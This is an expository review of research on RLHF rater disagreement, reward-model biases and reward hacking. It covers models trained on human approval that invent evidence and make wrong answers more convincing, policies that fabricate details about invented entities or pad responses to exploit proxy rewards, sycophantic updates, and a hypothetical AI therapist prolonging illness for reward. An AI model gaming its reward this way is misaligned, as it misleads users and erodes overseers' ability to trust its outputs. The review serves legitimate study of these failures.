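The choice of raters affects both the ratings and the models trained on them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Language models trained on women's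 ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. But people within each group also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so a reward model for one group would still average over people who disagree.

The wording of the question can also affect which clip a rater prefers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's choices without changing what they valued. In their driving game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip may show more points collected so far while another shows better driving towards the goal, so a rater's choice depends on which of these they think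 the question is about. Rewording the question shifted choices in some settings, and training the raters shifted them more reliably. When raters had to apply their training to a new task, however, they failed to follow one of the ways of judging they had been taught, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that collecting preferences is a form of survey design. They also cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

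Raters can disagree because they interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Each rater can be consistent, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the problem. A developer who mistakes these different interpretations for different values may build separate reward models when clearer instructions would be enough.

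Raters can compare responses or score them one at a time. A comparison shows which response is better but not by how much, while scores lose detail if the scale is coarse. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in three forms. Training on the original five-point scale lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a yes-or-no version. They didn't test pairwise comparisons, so the results are evidence for finer scales but don't show whether scoring works better than comparing.

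The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect:

| How the developer handles disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity discards most of the data, which may explain its poor result. The gap between averaging and majority voting is more informative because both rules turn a response's ratings into a single label, but averaging keeps some trace of the minority's view. The researchers chose to count less toxic text as success in these figures, and the raters' votes did not establish that measure.

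### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of chatbot responses. After setting aside ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The public release of the second dataset had left out the examples with the most disagreement.

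Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the response pairs that raters disagreed on to find out why. Length played a part in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Vague prompts accounted for about a fifth. For example, when asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, which more careful rating would not remove.

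Reward models gave the favoured response about as large a lead when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the developer had trained the models on every individual label. One large public reward model gave the favoured response an average 84% chance of winning when raters agreed, and 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Training on such a reward pushes a policy towards one side's taste almost as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

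Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They argue that value-laden labelling tasks have the same problem, though they accept that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A data-cleaning rule can therefore change the results substantially, but the cleaned labels may be no closer to anyone's values, since inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the rest.

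In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained each choice on a new page. The page sometimes showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps responses in ordinary labelling, but it suggests that a rater's written reason is weak evidence of why they made the choice.

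Wu also reversed some labels before fitting reward models. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop a developer could easily miss. Reversing the labels of close pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones, and real raters are likely to be least certain about close pairs.

### What a single score does with different raters

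Even when every rater has firm preferences and reports them accurately, raters can want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models trained with hidden context, which is information that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally likely to come up, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives.

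If the model predicted that a response would win more often on average than it does, lowering that response's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, every response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates.

Say that 55% of raters rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

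| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

If the data contain only A and B, A wins by 55 to 45. Adding C, which no rater ranks first, gives B the highest score. The fitted reward model then gives A only a 37% chance of beating B, although 55% of raters choose A over B, and the policy learns to write B instead of A.

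B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. But a developer may mistake the score for the majority's view, and the score depends on which responses happened to be in the comparison set. This scoring also gives raters a reason to misreport their rankings. If the 55% pretended to rank C above B, the Borda counts would become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, and A would win.

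Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and -1 to the other 80%, who find it mildly annoying. The average benefit is 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out, so a chatbot trained on the reward model learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The reward model's ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be a safeguard,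 because a minority with extreme preferences may want something harmful.

### Keeping the differences, and what it costs

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The labels don't record which standard applied, which makes it hidden context. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

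| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. Predicting a range did not help by itself. Judging by the low end suits safety better than fairness. In the Pell Grant example, the low end reflects the majority's annoyance, so the rule would still leave the information out. Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models that predict a range were better than ordinary ones at telling pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on, so a developer can send the divided pairs for closer review.

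To train a separate reward for each group, the developer must decide which groups count, and the low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups shows how much variation would remain. The developer could instead match the distribution of a model's answers to that of people's values, so that a view held by 30% of people appears in about 30% of answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have attempted this. This approach requires good data on how a population's values are distributed, and each user still receives a single answer.

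Personalised rewards aim to predict what one user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 2,830 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are accurate and relevant, but only one meets the user's own criteria. The best general-purpose model chose correctly at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. It did not see the user's profile, so its success came from the overlap between personal criteria and general ones. Reward models designed for personalisation scored 68% or less, and one performed at chance. The test had only one question per user, which disadvantaged the methods that learn from several. Real users also supply little data at first, so the same problem would arise in practice.

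### Rewarding what looks right

Raters can reward only what they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Both tasks had reliable answer keys, and raters earned more for correct judgments.

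For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own. Approval rose after training in every case, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often raters approved the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

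| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. (Hurried raters also tend to approve answers that are long, assertive or sycophantic, meaning that they flatter the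 user or agree with whatever the user believes.)

Later work has weakened the reading result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage. As a result, the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

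Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text problem, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the latter had been cut short. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

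Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest when the reward can't depend on the facts that would settle the question. A shortened passage is much easier for a developer to fix than a task whose correct answer no rater could verify in the time available, such as a long proof or a large change to a program. Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the problem, because a model without the relevant evidence can't reward correctness either.

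### Mistaking means for ends

Even raters who see everything and judge it well can produce a misleading reward, because people choose many things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and is thinking of her health. In the first case, her AI assistant should cook more vegetables, but in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

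The usual way of fitting a reward assumes people choose between two clips of behaviour by the reward earned within each. But people also consider the position each clip ends in. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters compare single steps from the same starting point and take the future into account, the fitted reward of each situation equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. A means to a good end then earns reward as though it were good in itself. The proof already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this.

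Their simplest example shows how much damage this can do. An agent starts in a waiting state that gives no reward and takes 100 steps to leave on average. It then passes through a stepping-stone state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 100, and returns to the waiting state. Repeating this loop averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy instead gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under the proxy, the agent can get 5 per step by staying on the stepping stone forever, compared with about 1.03 for repeating the loop. If it stays, its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

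Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must pass a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first, then for longer periods. If the reward model learned to value short periods of resistance, the AI therapist could get more reward by having the patient repeat them indefinitely than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

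The failure occurs only when the agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay at a step towards it indefinitely. The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and the therapist example is hypothetical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training treats a response as a single step, so judging what a response achieves is nearly the same as judging where it leads. The problem is more serious for agents and long conversations. Their experiments suggest that training raters to judge each clip by the standard the fitting method assumes would partly fix the problem.

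### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, however well they are measured. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a list of choices leaves out those reasons. Using a single score also assumes that people can trade any value against any other, but someone may care about both honesty and kindness without having an exchange rate between them. People's preferences also change over time and conflict between contexts, and a preference doesn't show whether acting on it is acceptable.

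Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They still see a use for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems can change what people want. A system may score well on satisfying preferences either by serving people or by shaping their preferences to suit what it offers.

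A defender of learned rewards can reply that preferences are evidence about values, and that the quality of this evidence varies. A hurried approval of a wrong answer is bad evidence, but developers can get better evidence by giving raters more time, the relevant sources and clearer questions. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before they choose. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about their values in particular situations and reconcile their answers into a target they endorse.

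The reply works well for mistakes of fact. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the trained models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. It works less well for questions of value, because someone has to decide which conditions of judgment are better, and that decision sets a standard of the kind that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate openly. Their proposal still needs people to judge whether a response is what a good assistant would write, and those people can be rushed, misread the question or disagree. More time and better sources may correct a mistaken approval, but two well-informed groups can still want different answers.

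## Finding what a reward model wrongly pays for

Training a reward model on human judgments can introduce errors that the judgments don't contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, barely more than chance. Yet reward models trained on this dataset disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that the researchers built to differ mainly in jargon.

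A reward model rewards a feature if adding that feature to a response raises the score, and does so wrongly if the score rises more than the response's improvement justifies. Developers can look for these errors by experiment, because a reward model can score many altered responses with little compute.

### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without a feature can give a misleading picture of what a reward model rewards, because the feature may occur alongside others that affect the score (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024, *RATE*). For example, if the most negative responses in a dataset also contained the most typos, a reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment would seem to reward positive sentiment.

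A better test is to change the feature and hold the rest fixed. A language model can do the rewriting, but it changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. They therefore rewrite twice. The language model turns a positive review negative, then turns that version positive again, and the developer compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, ignoring the original. Neither rewrite has typos, so the correction cancels out. This works on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature. It would fail if, for example, removing jargon also lost precision that the second rewrite couldn't restore.

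Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test four reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but that figure alone overstates the fault. They conflicted with people in only about 15% of pairs, because people usually chose the list too. Reward models also favoured sycophantic versions about as often as people did (about 50% of pairs for people), while language models acting as judges favoured them in roughly 75–85%.

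Deletion is a cruder edit that needs no rewriter. A program removes one feature from a response, such as its headings, and leaves every other word unchanged. The developer then scores both versions. This method suits only features that a program can cut out cleanly, so it doesn't work for vagueness, which isn't a separate part of the response.

Headings may help the reader, so a fall in the proxy reward when they are removed doesn't show that the proxy was wrong to reward them. The developer also has to score both versions with a gold reward. If removing the headings lowers the proxy reward by 0.5 standard deviations and the gold reward by 0.1, the proxy overvalued them by 0.4 relative to the gold reward.

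### How much of a gain is unsupported

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, combined deletion with two other procedures to find what policies learn to exploit. They built policies and proxies from three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The proxies learned from one pool of 111,515 response pairs, to which the three families contributed equally. With 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen proxies ranked 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly and the Llama proxies 79.7%. To compare proxies of equal accuracy, the researchers cut the Qwen proxy's training data to 3,000 pairs. The two proxies they used for reinforcement learning each scored 79.8%.

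The gold reward, which also labelled the training pairs, was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Their scores had a correlation of 0.925, and language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the average on about 86% of pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy for 600 steps, with a KL penalty and three random seeds per combination. They summarised each run with a capture index:

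capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations over a common set of base-policy responses. The index is 0 when the gold reward rises as much as the proxy reward, 1 when the gold reward doesn't rise at all, and above 1 when it falls. If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. The ratio is unstable when the proxy gain is small, so Wang and colleagues computed it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25.

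| Policy | Proxy | Capture index at step 600 | Growth in response length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 224 to 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 218 to 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 224 to 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 218 to 553 |

Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was therefore unsupported. The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept climbing, and the capture index went from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Deadweight loss, the researchers' term for the fall in gold reward from its peak, never exceeded 0.10 standard deviations. They credit the KL penalty. Single runs at other penalty weights fit that explanation, with a loss of 0.067 under a looser penalty and at most 0.007 under two tighter ones. (The same study also tested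 audits during training, which lowered the capture index.)

Some of the unsupported gain would occur even if the proxy had no systematic fault. The two proxies each had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If the relationship is linear, selecting responses that score one standard deviation higher on the proxy gains 0.71 standard deviations on the gold reward, and noise alone produces a capture index of 0.29. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Best-of-n, which can only select among the base policy's own responses, had indices close to 0.29, ranging from 0.24 to 0.37 at about 4 nats. The higher indices after 600 steps of reinforcement learning suggest that those policies had learned something that noise alone doesn't explain.

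The index also depends on the policy, so it doesn't measure the reward model alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama policies' higher figures to a weaker starting model, which limited how much training could improve real quality.

### What the policies learned to supply

To find features that the proxy might wrongly reward, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to one prompt that the gold reward scored almost the same and the proxy scored far apart. Of the 228 pairs they used, 108 came from batches of 256 drafts by a base policy, and 120 paired a policy's first answer to a prompt with its last. A language model listed the features that one response had and the other lacked, without indicating which response was better. Matching on gold reward was essential because, in a pilot without it, the lists mostly described differences in quality.

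Five features appeared mainly in the response with the higher proxy reward: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of external resources, and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and no response addressed the grader. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search that started from 50 pairs scored by a different reward model and tested each proposed explanation by altering the response. The search produced six candidate explanations, which are easier to test than "long" or "confident" because they are more specific.

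Pairing identifies behaviours that the reward model may wrongly reward, and deleting those behaviours from responses tests whether it does. Wang and colleagues wrote eight programs that each removed one behaviour, and checked that the programs did not change the substance of the responses. For example, none of 10,907 deletions of a closing summary removed the line that gave the answer. A behaviour's share of the unsupported gain is the average unsupported reward that deleting it removes, divided by the total unsupported gain.

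| Policy | Proxy | Formatting | All eight behaviours | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 4% or less | 6% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 4% or less | 9% | 22% |

The total for all eight behaviours can be lower than the figure for formatting because some have negative shares. In the pairing exercise, closing summaries seemed the most likely cause of unsupported reward, since 91% of mentions were on the side with the higher proxy reward. But in most combinations, deleting them lowered gold reward more than proxy reward, which means the proxy had been under-rewarding them and shows that a feature can accompany unsupported reward without causing it. Resource lists, by contrast, accounted for about 5% of the unsupported gain under the Llama proxy, more than formatting did.

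Wang and colleagues used a different method for length, since the deletions barely changed it. They compared the three seeds' responses to the same prompt at the same training step, and measured how unsupported reward rose with length. Longer responses also earned slightly more gold reward for Qwen policies, but less for Llama policies. They conjecture that the Qwen policies elaborate while the Llama policies pad. These estimates are correlations, and they overlap with the effect of formatting, because bulleted answers tend to be longer. Length and the eight behaviours together explain at most about half of the unsupported gain.

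The timing of the test matters as much as the method. When a Qwen policy was trained against a Qwen proxy, formatting's share was −20% at step 100 and 35% at step 600. Best-of-n showed no unsupported reward for formatting. On the base policies' responses, extra length raised the proxy and gold rewards by almost the same amount. A developer who audited only those responses would have cleared both formatting and length. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that the importance of the attributes a reward model relies on varies between datasets, so the choice of prompts matters too.

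Larger models show the same pattern. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of responses with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training and stayed flat during the next stage, which rewards only verifiably correct answers. Measuring how much of the added formatting helps readers would require a deletion test on those models.

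### Probing with false premises and invented entities

Ordinary training prompts seldom contain a false premise or ask about something that doesn't exist, so the first two procedures can't reveal much about how a reward model treats responses to such prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote two sets of probes for the two base policies and the twelve trained ones. In the first, each model answered 300 factual questions, asked neutrally and then with hints, such as the user saying they think a particular wrong answer is right but aren't sure. The second consisted of questions about 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies, including one about the provisions of a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response is for the model to say that it can't verify that the thing exists.

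| Policy | Proxy | Neutral questions answered correctly | Neutral questions left unanswered | Details made up about invented entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | none (base policy) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (base policy) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

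The Qwen proxy rewarded confident, specific answers, even when the details were made up. On the base policies' responses, it scored made-up details about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it fabricated details in 97% to 100% of probes. The Llama proxy rewarded responses that looked diligent. Policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

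The base policies already fabricated most of the time, and training on the Qwen proxy made them do so nearly always. Training on the Llama proxy caused a larger change, a steep fall in fabrication, because the models almost stopped answering. On the Llama base policy's responses, the Llama proxy also scored made-up details above honest uncertainty, by 0.56 standard deviations, yet the policy trained on it fabricated far less than before. A proxy's scores on the base policy's responses therefore don't always predict what training will produce.

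The flat gold reward had not revealed any of this. Wang and colleagues averaged it over general prompts, and that average can stay steady while a model loses the ability to answer simple factual questions.

The results for sycophancy were different. Within each model, both proxies gave about the same reward to responses that adopted the user's wrong suggestion as to those that didn't, but the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that adopted it. After training, the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion had changed by at most 9 percentage points, so sycophancy persisted without growing. The figure for the Llama policy under the Llama proxy means little, because that model gave so few definite answers. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a proxy that rewarded agreement.

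### Building a reward out of readable features

An auditor starts with an opaque reward model and tries to identify what it rewards. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, worked in the opposite direction, which they called reverse reward engineering. They built simple rewards from known features, trained language models on them, and checked whether a gold reward also rose.

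The first reward was the number of words in the response divided by 100. The second multiplied this by the fraction of three-word sequences that were not repeats. The third also multiplied by relevance, a similarity score between the question and the response from a model built for document search. The last reward depended on the kind of question. For open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, it was the same as the third. For closed questions, such as how many films a series has, it left out length and measured similarity to a reference answer.

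Kim and Seo trained 7-billion-parameter models for up to 5,000 steps and scored them every 500 steps with a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model. When they rewarded only length, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. They suspect that earlier work found length sufficient because it stopped training after 400 steps at most. Rewarding only relevance did no better. Adding a repetition penalty to the length reward made the fall smaller, and adding relevance as well mostly prevented it. With separate rules for open and closed questions, the gold reward kept rising throughout training.

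The table gives the rank correlation between each reward and the gold reward over the course of training on two datasets. The last column shows how closely the models trained on the second dataset matched reference answers on a separate set of language tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Reward used in training | Correlation, first dataset | Correlation, second dataset | Score on other tasks |
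| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base policy) | – | – | 34.9 |
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 7.4 |
| Length and repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 13.1 |
| Length, repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 22.6 |
| Separate rules for open and closed questions | 0.99 | 0.97 | 34.9 |
| The gold model itself | – | – | 17.3 |

A correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that the gold model scores only these few features. The correlation was computed over about ten checkpoints of one training run, and any two quantities that both rise at every checkpoint have a rank correlation of 1. In a standard test on pairs of responses, the final hand-written reward picked the better response 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the gold model. The experiment does show that a gold reward can rise for thousands of steps while the policy is trained on a reward that contains no human comparisons and can't check facts on open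 questions. A rising gold reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned more than to write enough and stay on the subject.

The gold model also has its own biases. Training directly on it produced the highest win rate with GPT-4 as the judge, 44.0% against 37.2% for the hand-written reward, but halved the score on other tasks. The hand-written reward left that score unchanged, perhaps partly because its rule for closed questions used reference answers. The gold reward also didn't always match GPT-4's judgments. On another benchmark judged by GPT-4, the model trained only for length beat the models trained on two public reward models, although its gold reward had dropped sharply. Kim and Seo acknowledge that their gold model may not reflect the true reward, and that they tested general helpfulness but not safety or reasoning.

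### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can inherit biases from the text its underlying language model was pretrained on, rather than learn them from its preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows this by scoring every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

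The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement moderately higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships moderately lower. The ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement for the Llama-based models.

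The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama in training. As in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that reward is a scaled log ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted the ratio so that words neither model would use don't dominate. "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" next to last, above only a formatting mark.

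More preference data weakened the inheritance. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. These results are for one-word answers, and the researchers cite only preliminary evidence that longer answers follow the same pattern. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. Comparing two reward models trained on the same labels can reveal the difference, but inspecting the labels can't, because nobody who supplied them chose between the two words.

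The difference between Qwen and Llama may not explain why one of Wang and colleagues' two proxies rewarded specifics and the other diligence. To match the proxies' accuracy, they trained one on 3,000 pairs and the other on 20,000, and the reinforcement learning used only one proxy from each model family. The amount of data or chance variation in a single training run could also have caused the difference.

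The only measurable effect of a shared origin in that study was that proxies gave responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations more unsupported reward than proxies from other families did. This difference existed before any optimisation, and policies didn't learn to exploit a related proxy any faster than an unrelated one. At 4 nats, the capture index differed by 0.002 between the two (95% interval −0.100 to 0.101). Switching to a reward model from another family removes a bias in comparisons between models, but there's little reason to expect it to reduce reward hacking.

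### Two cases from OpenAI

OpenAI gave two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the update's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

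Wang and colleagues' conjecture would predict this for a reward that favors agreement. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

The update did well on the offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In the user trial, OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things. It had just added the same kind of signal to training, so the trial was a poor check on that signal's faults. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' favourable reaction than to some testers' sense that something was off, and later called this the wrong decision.

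The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen the Nerdy personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that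 didn't. The reward scored the outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This comparison has the weakness that Reber and colleagues describe, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have been higher for playful responses in general, with goblins as a side effect. Deleting only the goblins and scoring the responses again would have shown whether the goblins themselves raised the reward. The simpler comparison was still enough to decide which reward to remove.

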